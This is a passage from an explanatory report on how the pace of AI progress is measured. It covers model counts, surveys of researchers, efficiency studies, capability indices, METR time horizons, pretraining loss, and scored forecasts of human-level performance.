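AlexNet and AlphaGo were both far ahead of earlier programs, but two cases can't show whether such advances are becoming more common. The answer also depends on whether one measures the number of innovations per year, their size, or the number per researcher, which can move in different directions. Suppose that 100 researchers produce four innovations in a year, each of which doubles the efficiency of programs. Ten years later, 1,000 researchers produce ten innovations in a year, each of which raises efficiency by 20%. Innovations have become more frequent, but a year's work now improves efficiency about sixfold instead of 16-fold, and the number per researcher has fallen by three quarters.

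### Counts of notable systems

Epoch AI keeps a large database of AI models and marks some as notable. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses it to count notable models by year. There were about 30 in 2014, 91 in 2022, 119 in 2023, 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025. Taken literally, these counts mean that notable advances became about four times as frequent between 2014 and 2023, then a fifth less frequent by 2025.

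The rules for inclusion explain part of this pattern. According to the database's documentation, Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model is notable if it has more than 5,000 citations, has more than a million monthly users, has set a record on a recognised benchmark, or is historically significant. A model also qualifies if it cost more than $1 million to train, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher. Staff can add other models at their discretion.

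Some of these tests favour recent years. More benchmarks mean more records to break, and few AI systems had a million users before chatbots. The citation test favours earlier years, because new papers have had little time to collect citations.

Epoch AI's staff also search harder for recent models. They follow new releases from the main AI companies, but rely mostly on textbooks and reviews for models from before 2010. In June 2026 the whole database, including models that are not notable, held 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 from later years. That is fewer than four a year over about six decades, then about 200 a year. These figures don't show how much of the increase comes from growth in the field and how much from growth in record-keeping.

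The newest counts are too low because less prominent models can take months to enter the database. Stanford HAI took its figures from the database in February 2026 and warns that the totals for past years change as Epoch AI adds models, so the small drop from 2024 to 2025 could disappear. Late additions don't explain the drop from 119 to 98 as easily.

The definition of "notable" has changed too. An earlier version of Epoch AI's rules, the *Epoch Database Guide*, required only 1,000 citations, and its public data page, *AI models*, still gives that number. A higher threshold removes models from the count without any change in what researchers have achieved.

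A more basic problem is that counting models is not the same as counting innovations. A company can release several versions built on the same idea, and OpenAI alone released 19 of the notable models of 2025. The database also includes only trained systems with a learned component, so it leaves out purely theoretical work and chess programs whose rules people wrote entirely by hand.

A list of algorithms shows the opposite trend. Thompson and Sherry searched textbooks for important problems that computers can solve exactly, such as sorting a list, and found 113 families of algorithms. In the 1970s, researchers created 23 new families and improved 34% of the existing ones. Both rates fell afterwards. Some algorithms may already have been as good as mathematics allows, and researchers may have moved to approximate methods, which the study excluded and which include most of machine learning.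 Textbooks are also slow to include recent discoveries, so this list probably undercounts later years, whereas Epoch AI's list probably undercounts early ones.

### What researchers said about the pace

Between 2012 and 2017 Robin Hanson informally asked about 15 AI experts, who had all worked in their subfield for at least 20 years, how far it had come in the past 20 years compared with how far it still had to go to reach human-level ability. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020) reports that four said progress was getting faster, three that it was steady and two that it was slowing. The other six did not answer, or Hanson may not have asked them.

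AI Impacts turned the answers about distance into dates with a simple calculation:

years remaining = 20 / (fraction covered in 20 years) − 20

The median answer implied human-level AI in 2392. An answer of 5% given in 2012 produces that year, because if 5% of the path took 20 years, the whole path would take 400, with 380 still to go. An answer of 10% would give 2192. Hanson's own guess for the areas he knew best was 5–10%, so his uncertainty alone spans the two centuries between those dates.

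The calculation assumes that progress continues at its past average rate and that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. At a constant rate, a subfield that covered 5% of the distance in the 20 years to 2012 would reach human level around 2390. If its speed doubled every 20 years, it would get there around 2080. Four of the nine people who answered Hanson's question about pace thought their subfield was speeding up.

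The 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked machine-learning researchers similar questions. They reported how many years they had worked in an area, what fraction of the distance to human level it had covered in that time, and whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of those years. The second half was the answer from 67% of them. AI Impacts used 107 of the 111 answers about distance and dropped those that put progress at 100% or more.

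| Survey and experience | Answers | Median implied year |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson, at least 20 years | about 15 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years | 8 | 2162 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years | 69 | 2044 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 2056 |

Experienced researchers' estimates implied much later dates, perhaps because their averages included slow decades that younger colleagues had missed. Less experienced people may also have overrated recent advances. Some of the remaining gap may exist because Hanson's group included specialists in analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, two areas missing from the 2016 survey.

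The two surveys do not clearly disagree about acceleration. Even if two thirds of the experts Hanson might have asked thought progress was speeding up, a random group of nine would include four or fewer who thought so about 14% of the time.

The career question cannot distinguish one burst of progress from continuing acceleration. For someone who entered the field in 2006, the second half of those ten years began in 2011, just before AlexNet. AlexNet and its immediate consequences would be enough to make that half look faster, even if progress didn't speed up afterwards.

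### How far the advances stood above the trend

Constantin's 2017 survey compared the effect of deep learning across several tasks. She found jumps above the earlier trend in image and speech recognition, but none in strategy games or in language tasks with a long enough record. In one question-answering test, for example, scores jumped around 2006, but the first neural networks used on it, in 2014, brought no such jump over the previous year's best systems. The evidence was unclear for machine translation, where the measures differed, and for Atari, which had no comparable record from before deep learning.

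Constantin speculated that deep learning might work best on sensory data such as images and sound. That guess looks much weaker now that deep learning also works well on text. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, a neural network that weighs the connections between all the words in a passage, and it became the basis of today's chatbots. Her finding about strategy games also depends on how you measure AlphaGo's lead, which Christiano and Yudkowsky disputed. In chess, though, neural networks did bring only modest gains.

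Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, sharply improved speech recognition in 2011, image recognition in 2012 and computer Go in 2015–16. These appear as three jumps on progress curves but might reflect only one underlying idea. Jumps can also become more frequent simply because researchers apply an existing idea to more tasks.

AI Impacts searched the history of technology for discontinuities and found ten events that each brought more than 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, including the first nuclear weapons and a high-temperature superconductor discovered in the 1980s. None was an advance in AI, and the jumps it measured in chess and on ImageNet were each equivalent to less than ten years of progress. These results suggest that very large jumps are possible but unusual. They can't be used to estimate how often such jumps happen in AI, because AI Impacts looked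 especially at cases that seemed likely to be abrupt, and few of them concerned AI.

### A few large innovations or many small ones

Researchers can measure the size of innovations more directly in language models by training old and new designs side by side. They usually express an improvement as how much less computation the new design needs to reach the same performance, as in the ImageNet studies of algorithmic progress.

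In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 200 published test results from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given performance halved every eight to nine months. They also estimated that the transformer contributed a 3-fold to 46-fold gain, out of a total of about 22,000-fold over those years. On a log scale, that is 11% to 38% of the total, so smaller improvements could account for much of the rest.

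Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for those improvements by experiment. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation it needed. Most of the modern components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold.

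But when the researchers trained networks of different sizes, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. The other large gain came from a better way to divide a computing budget between model size and the amount of training text. An influential rule from 2020 had favoured larger models too strongly. The "Chinchilla" rule, which increases both equally, replaced it in 2022. The table shows the estimated gains at the scale of 2023 models.

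| Change | Saving in computation | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Older budget rule to Chinchilla | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

By this estimate, two changes account for 88% of the progress, and one of them corrected an earlier mistake. The estimated total gain is 6.5 times smaller than the full 22,000-fold gain. The difference could come from better data or from many small innovations that nobody tested. Even if it came entirely from small innovations, the two large changes would still account for about 72% of the 22,000-fold gain on a log scale.

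A smooth efficiency curve is therefore weak evidence of a steady flow of new ideas. The computing budgets of notable models grew about fourfold a year, and each increase widened the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. Efficiency measured against the LSTM could therefore keep rising for years after the last important discovery. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of progressively larger transformers that all use the same additional technique. Their efficiency rises by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at twofold when measured against ordinary transformers.

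The main weakness is that the experiments were small. The largest LSTM run used less than 10^17 arithmetic operations, while the 352-fold figure applies to models trained with about 10^22, some 100,000 times as many. Epoch AI calls such an extrapolation heroic. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule kept their majority share when Gundlach and colleagues varied the measured difference in scaling by 25% in either direction, but a different pattern at large scale could change the result by more than that. Researchers have also spent far more time tuning transformers than large LSTMs, which may exaggerate the gap between them.

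Whether an innovation looks like a breakthrough also depends on the measure. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* gives the example of FlashAttention, a 2022 method that makes transformers run faster and use memory better. The amount of text that models could handle at once grew slowly before FlashAttention and sharply afterwards, while their accuracy at predicting text improved fairly steadily throughout. FlashAttention doesn't change the number of arithmetic operations, so it doesn't count as progress on Gundlach and colleagues' measure.

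### Whether breakthroughs follow data or algorithms

In a 2016 essay, the scientist and entrepreneur Alexander Wissner-Gross argued that breakthroughs are limited more by the availability of datasets than of algorithms. He listed six breakthroughs, from speech recognition in 1994 to DeepMind's Atari results in 2015. On average, they came 18 years after the main algorithm but less than three years after the dataset. The Atari results came 23 years after the learning algorithm (1992) and two years after the collection of games (2013). If he was right, the frequency of breakthroughs depends on how often people release good datasets, and forecasters should watch for new ones.

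Six examples chosen in hindsight are weak support for this. The short lag is also partly a result of how it is measured, because a program can't set a record on ImageNet before ImageNet exists. The long lag depends on which earlier version of a method counts as its invention. Convolutional networks date from the 1980s, but AlexNet also needed fast graphics processors and a program that used them well. Chess is a poor fit too, because Wissner-Gross credited Deep Blue's victory partly to a collection of grandmaster games, yet the machine depended heavily on its speed. The self-taught version of AlphaGo needed no human games.

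The evidence that data matters is better for language models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of published model-building recipes and public text collections, with one recipe and one collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They tested the models mostly on multiple-choice questions. Newer text cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 collection held web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection drew on a far larger part of the web and used a trained filter to choose text likely to improve a model.

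This result is compatible with the transformer's dominance in Gundlach and colleagues' study, because the 2019 recipe, GPT-2, was already a transformer. Together, the two studies suggest a large design change in 2017, followed by a period in which most of the gains at small scale came from better training text. The gains from data and recipes can't be separated neatly, however. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44, but the yearly rate that Patel and Han report for both changes together amounts to only about 15-fold over six years.

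They also warn that careful filtering may help small models most, since large ones have the capacity to learn from poorer text. Many design improvements mainly kept very large training runs from failing, a benefit that doesn't show up in small experiments. And because most of the collections came from the same archive of web pages, the gains from better filtering will eventually run out.

### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

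The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), started from a simple relation:

rate of progress = research productivity × number of researchers

For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. But maintaining that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s, so each researcher's contribution to the growth rate fell by nearly 7% a year. The economists found similar declines in agriculture, medicine and the American economy as a whole. One explanation, which Thompson and Sherry also offer for the slowdown in exact algorithms, is that researchers find the easy ideas first.

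Falling productivity per researcher does not necessarily slow a field down. Chips improved at a steady rate because research effort grew as fast as productivity fell, and AI could speed up if effort grows faster than productivity falls. Stanford HAI's figures are consistent with a decline in output per unit of effort. The number of notable models fell by a fifth from 2023 to 2025, while the number of AI publications kept growing. Over the same two years, the world's computing capacity for AI grew about 3.3-fold a year, or 11-fold in total. But companies use much of that capacity to run finished models for customers, and one model in 2025 may represent a larger advance than one in 2023.

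Economists who apply this argument to AI software estimate the returns to research, which can be expressed as the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. A value of 1 means steady exponential progress requires effort to grow at the same rate. The value matters most if AI systems take over the research, because better software then adds to research effort. In that case, each improvement leads to a larger one and progress accelerates if the value is above 1, while the process fades out if it is below 1.

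Epoch AI's review finds that published estimates of the returns to research effort fall both above and below 1, with wide uncertainty. It describes one error that makes estimates too low and another that makes them too high. Many estimates assume that software efficiency improves threefold a year, while Epoch AI's best guess is about tenfold, with a range from 2 to 50, and faster improvement from the same effort means higher returns. But if much of the gain came from using a few innovations at larger scale, researchers deserve less credit for it, and further progress may require ever larger computers, regardless of the number of researchers.

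### Mathematical discoveries made by AI

AI systems have recently begun to produce important results in mathematics very quickly. These need a separate count because they are discoveries made by AI rather than innovations in how AI works, and a single new model can produce hundreds of them. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude models.

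djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 fell in the six months before December 2026, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025. The most in any earlier year was four. The recent rate is therefore at least 70 times the earlier average. It cannot last long on this list, since at most 68 of the problems remain, enough for about 13 months at the same pace.

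Other counts use different lists. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the results on 372 problems that OpenAI released on 6 October. These included 90 of the 500 problems on ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a list that AI models rank by estimated importance. About 63% of the results were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases, so counting only full solutions lowers the total from 372 to about 234.

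By both counts, AI does more than search for counterexamples, which might be easier for a machine than finding a general proof. Counterexamples made up 21% of OpenAI's results. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, they made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

Steady progress in AI can produce a sudden burst of solved problems. If many open problems are about equally difficult, a steadily improving model will solve few of them until it reaches that level, and then solve many at once. The size of the burst depends on how many problems mathematicians had left unsolved at that level.

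In mathematics, these results temporarily reverse the trend that Bloom and colleagues described. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of OpenAI's results used $100 to $1,000 of computing. That doesn't count failed attempts, and the model attempted about 4,000 problems. If failures cost as much as successes, the total was about $1,100 to $11,000 per result, excluding the cost of developing the model.

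## Whether measured progress has accelerated since 2024

The burst of mathematical results in 2026 does not by itself show that AI is improving faster than before. To test for acceleration, researchers need a measure that still separates models after several years, and few individual benchmarks do. ARC-AGI-3, for example, went from almost unsolved to almost fully solved within months, so researchers can't use it to compare the pace of progress in 2026 and 2023.

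### Shorter times to human level

A widely shared 2021 chart by Douwe Kiela and colleagues shows how long machines took to reach human scores on successive benchmarks. They took about two decades on early tests of telephone speech and handwritten digits, but about a year on GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018. The cases above fit the pattern. Programs took five years from the first ImageNet contest to beat Karpathy's score, and under six months to beat the median first-time player on most levels of ARC-AGI-3.

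These times are weak evidence of acceleration, because later benchmarks also differ from earlier ones in how far below people programs start. If programs gain 4 points a year, they need ten years to match people from 40 points below, but only two years from 8 points below. Selection also shortens the recent times. If a chart drawn in 2021 includes only tests that machines have passed, any test on it from 2018 took three years or less, while one from 1998 could have taken 23.

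Developers also use benchmarks differently now. Researchers in the 1990s had to build a separate program to read handwritten digits, whereas a company can now run an existing general model on a new test within days. But benchmark designers now often choose tasks because current models fail them, which should lengthen the time before models do well.

### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, proposed a way to compare models that never took the same test. Their method gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, both on the same scale. It also gives each benchmark a slope, which is steep if its questions are all about equally hard. The predicted score is

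score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model scores 50% on a test when its capability equals the test's difficulty. Suppose model A has taken only an easy test and model C only a hard one, and both scored 50%. Model B took both and scored 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. If both slopes are 2, then by the formula, B's capability is one unit above the easy test's difficulty and one unit below the hard test's. The hard test is therefore two units harder than the easy one, so C is two units more capable than A.

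With real data, a computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and left out models with three scores or fewer. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would not change any prediction, so they fixed one benchmark's difficulty at zero. They also fixed that benchmark's slope at one. They gave the computer no release dates or computing budgets, so the method does not assume a trend over time.

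Epoch AI regularly updates its Epoch Capabilities Index, which scores Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The index uses a formula with the same form as the one behind Elo ratings, and as with Elo, a steady rise in score need not mean a steady rise in usefulness.

A single number also hides differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involved images.

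### The steeper line

Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the record scores, choosing the meeting point that gave the best fit. The lines met in April 2024, after which capabilities rose 1.95 times as fast. When they ran the same procedure on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. They concluded that the procedure can flag a possible acceleration but needs support from other evidence.

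Epoch AI then ran a fuller test on 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 had set a record. The bend again fell in April 2024, and the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so the analysts compared them on two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. The line with a bend scored better on both. When the analysts repeatedly resampled the data, it scored better 90% of the time on one criterion and about 80% on the other. The 90% interval was 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the bend.

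That interval ends just before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. The method may have produced the early date, since two connected lines can only approximate a sudden jump by bending before it.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) avoided this problem by also fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. It compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to earlier results and checking its predictions for the following six months. The separate lines predicted best on three of four measures (the index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics tests). Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

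The fourth measure, a coding test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies had not trained their models for those conditions. However, it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The three measures that showed acceleration consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have accelerated as much.

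The size of the change depends on the starting point. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated a slope of 14 points a year for reasoning models since September 2024 and 6 for non-reasoning models. The non-reasoning line looks shallow partly because it starts with GPT-4, whose score was unusually high for March 2023. In the longer series, the record rose from between 104 and 109 in December 2021 to 126 with GPT-4, or about 13 to 17 points a year. It gained only four more points by June 2024. By these figures, progress after 2024 returned to an earlier speed following a lull. However, the 2021 scores are very uncertain, with margins of ten points or more.

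The trend since 2024 has nonetheless predicted scores well. Extended to 9 November 2026, it gives a score of about 168, with a 90% range from 164 to 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2, released that day, set a record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. That is at the top of the range. In mid-August the record had been two points below the trend line, so the recent rise partly made up for a slow summer. Bogaart and her co-authors call Fable's score "just one data point". Epoch AI had also just changed its scoring method, which moved recent models' scores by about a point on average.

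Models with similar index scores can also differ widely in practical work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test of six models on 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. In a follow-up that November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the index but differed by 17 points when staff graded their work by hand. Astra averaged 65% of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, and no model fully met that standard on any task.

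### The length of software tasks

METR's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which a model succeeds half the time. It has no upper limit, which should make it easier to follow over many years. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on each task, has each model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. METR has applied the idea to driving, but its main series covers software.

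AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the method's developers, discusses an estimate of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. This is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks, not how long the model can work. The table gives METR's estimates for selected models, as Epoch AI listed them.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Confidence interval |
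|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | 4 to 15 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 2 to 10 minutes |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22 minutes | 12 to 41 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 1.1 to 4.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20 hours |

The estimates shift between versions of METR's data. Understanding AI, for instance, gives 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5.

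METR's researchers identified a possible change in 2024, when the doubling time fell from seven months to four, a 75% increase in speed. Epoch AI used a two-line fit to estimate a 40% increase, which it dates to October 2024.

A rough calculation from the table gives similar doubling times of 7.1 months from GPT-3 to o1-preview and 3.9 months from o1-preview to Claude Opus 4.5. But if the break is placed at GPT-4, the doubling time is 6.5 months before it and 5.6 months after, and most of the acceleration disappears. As with the index, progress was slow in the 18 months after GPT-4, so the size of the speed-up depends on whether those months are counted before or after the break.

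Uncertainty about the newest model, Claude Opus 4.5, matters just as much. The doubling time since o1-preview would be 6.3 months, close to the old trend, if the model is at the bottom of its interval, and 2.5 months if it is at the top.

The interval is wide because METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough. Opus 4.5 averaged 75% on the existing ones, and when a model fails few tasks, it is hard to estimate the task length at which its success rate would drop to half. Adding longer tasks is slow, because somebody has to spend days or weeks on each to establish the human time. Ho and colleagues found a close relationship between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon. If it still held at an index score of 174, the horizon would be around 120 hours, or three working weeks. A year after Opus 4.5, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities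 are improving rapidly* that such capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

METR's tasks leave out some of what makes software useful. METR's *Notes* summarise a finding from another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code from recent models that passed the automatic tests.

### The fall in pretraining loss

Pretraining is the stage at which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. Researchers measure its success with the loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the text that actually comes next:

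loss = average of −log(probability given to the correct next piece)

Loss can also be expressed as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Loss has no human baseline and does not saturate as quickly as a test score, but companies seldom publish it.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released perplexity figures for the company's models since GPT-3.5, hoping that AI companies would use perplexity as a shared measure when setting safety standards (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the data for METR. All 13 models had predicted the same code from OpenAI's own software, which OpenAI had kept out of their training. Their loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February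 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, loss fell more in the last nine months than in the previous four years or so.

A faster fall is surprising because each equal cut in loss normally takes a larger multiple of computing power than the one before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports two worries about the data. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape was a measurement artefact, and OpenAI had tested the models on only a small amount of code. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in 2024, it also began dividing text into pieces that tend to be longer, and so harder to predict, than before. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the figures understate progress before 2026 and exaggerate the break, but the change came too early to explain the steep fall since February.

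Loss also failed to reflect most of the progress of the preceding years. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and their scores on the index differ by 27 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and learns from whether it succeeds.

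In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), made the same point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which included the company's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thought that loss, as the basis for a limit on AI development, left out too much, was easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

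The index has not shown a break of similar size. Between February and November 2026 its record rose by about 18 points, or 23 a year. That is well above the usual 14, but the period ends with an unusually high score. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. This ability affects benchmark scores but not pretraining loss, so the two measures can diverge.

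### More spending, or better methods?

Faster hardware growth probably did not cause the 2024 change. Bogaart and her co-authors report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Companies could still have spent more on running each model, since reasoning models use far more computation per answer. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues against this as the main cause. One test is whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the time horizon, because spending could not keep pace with that indefinitely.

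Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than computing power to the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models of 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number. He still considered computing power perhaps the most important resource for research.

Ho and colleagues' results suggest the same. They estimated how much capability extra computing power adds by comparing Llama models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, and attributed the rest of the rise in capabilities to better algorithms, including better data. By this estimate, the computation needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. With a constant computing budget, capabilities would still have risen by 0.3 units a year, more than half of the actual 0.55. The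 estimate is very uncertain, because results from the three Llama families ranged from no saving to a 50-fold saving each year. Also, a large contribution from algorithms explains an acceleration only if that contribution grew.

### One speed-up or several

Reinforcement learning is the explanation that best fits the timing of the 2024 change. Companies began to use it on a large scale when they introduced reasoning models, and the clearest gains came in programming and mathematics, where correct answers are easiest to reward.

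If reinforcement learning is the cause, companies that adopted it later should have sped up later. The forum writer nostalgebraist found such a pattern in the index, as described in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the overall record followed whichever was ahead. By this reading, Anthropic's acceleration may be the same change a year later, and explaining it would not require AI systems that speed up research.

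Others see AI-assisted research as the cause of the later change. METR (2026) cites two self-reported estimates of how much AI had raised researchers' productivity, about fourfold from Anthropic and about twofold from METR's own work, and notes that both came with strong cautions. In another METR note, Thomas Kwa used standard economic assumptions and Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI to calculate that coding agents had more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. But a researcher who works twice as fast doesn't necessarily make twice the progress, because experiments also need computing power. AI assistance also can't easily explain the 2024 change, since coding agents were still weak then.

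METR also found an acceleration in Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) shows that the data also fit well with a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. That would leave a smaller speed-up to attribute to AI assistance. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that Anthropic's index differs from Epoch AI's because it contains more coding and autonomous tasks, while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch AI's. He would watch Anthropic's more closely for signs that AI is speeding up its own development.

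The break in OpenAI's loss may have a simpler explanation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied its accumulated research and unused computing power all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. Averaged over the whole period since 2022, the loss fell by about 0.045 a year, which is twice the earlier rate rather than seven times. If gw is right, the loss should soon fall more slowly again as the backlog runs out. If it keeps falling by 0.156 a year through 2027, delayed work will no longer be enough to explain it.

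## How accurate projected dates for human-level performance have been

Nobody can yet score most forecasts of human-level AI, because their dates have not arrived. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The forecasts that have resolved were mostly about single tasks or benchmarks and were made only a few years ahead.

### What researchers expected in 2016

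In mid-2016 AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when 32 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for the task in less than a year if it chose to. For each task, the researchers estimated how many years it would take for the chance of feasibility to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In February 2023 a reviewer compared the median answers with what AI developers had publicly shown. To allow a year for building the systems, he used the forecasts for the first five and a half years after the survey.

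| Task | Even chance by | Achieved by February 2023, in the reviewer's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | yes |
| Win at the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | no |
| Answer factual questions better than experts | 2021 | yes |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2021 | no |
| Fold laundry as well as people | 2021 | no |
| Translate as well as bilingual people | 2023 | no |
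| Transcribe speech as well as people | 2026 | yes |
| Write good Python code | 2026 | yes |
| Generate a video from a photograph | 2026 | yes |
| Beat a human in a 5 km race, with a robot | 2026 | no |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2046 | no |
| Find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | no |

The answers implied that about nine of the 32 tasks would be feasible by then, and the reviewer judged that ten were. The total was about right, but the errors followed a pattern. Six tasks, most of them involving language or programming, became feasible years before their median dates. Four of the eight tasks that the researchers gave at least an even chance were still not feasible. Three of these were video games and the other was folding laundry.

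The Brier score, which is the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, was 0.21. The reviewer rounded nearly every forecast down to one of the three stated probabilities. That put 24 tasks at 10%, of which six happened, seven at 50%, and one at 90%, which also happened:

Brier score = (6 × 0.9² + 18 × 0.1² + 7 × 0.5² + 1 × 0.1²) / 32 = 0.21

Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, and shuffling the researchers' probabilities among the tasks would have scored 0.27 on average, so the researchers knew something about which tasks would come first. But giving every task the same 28% chance, or nine in 32, would have scored 0.22. By this scoring, the task-by-task answers added almost nothing to a good guess at how many tasks would be achieved, partly because the rounding turned a 40% forecast into 10%.

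The dates had no strong overall bias. The researchers would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner. Some of the judgements are debatable. For example, the reviewer decided that no program had beaten professionals at all Atari games, although Agent57 had outscored DeepMind's professional tester on all 57 games in 2020. Counting that task as achieved raises the score to 0.24.

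The wording of the question also affected the dates. Researchers who were asked when a computer-written song would have an even chance of reaching the top forty said in ten years. Others were asked how likely this was to happen within ten years, and they put the chance at only 27.5%. The score of 0.21 covers only the first kind of question.

By mid-2026, 28 of the 32 median dates had passed, so scoring them again would be a much better test. The largest miss may be in mathematics. The researchers' median date for AI finding and proving top-level theorems was 2066, and they gave only a 10% chance of it happening by 2026. AI systems have since proved the Riemann hypothesis and resolved dozens of other famous problems. People posed those problems, so it is less clear that AI can also choose what is worth proving, but the median was about 40 years too late for the proofs themselves.

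### Later surveys of researchers

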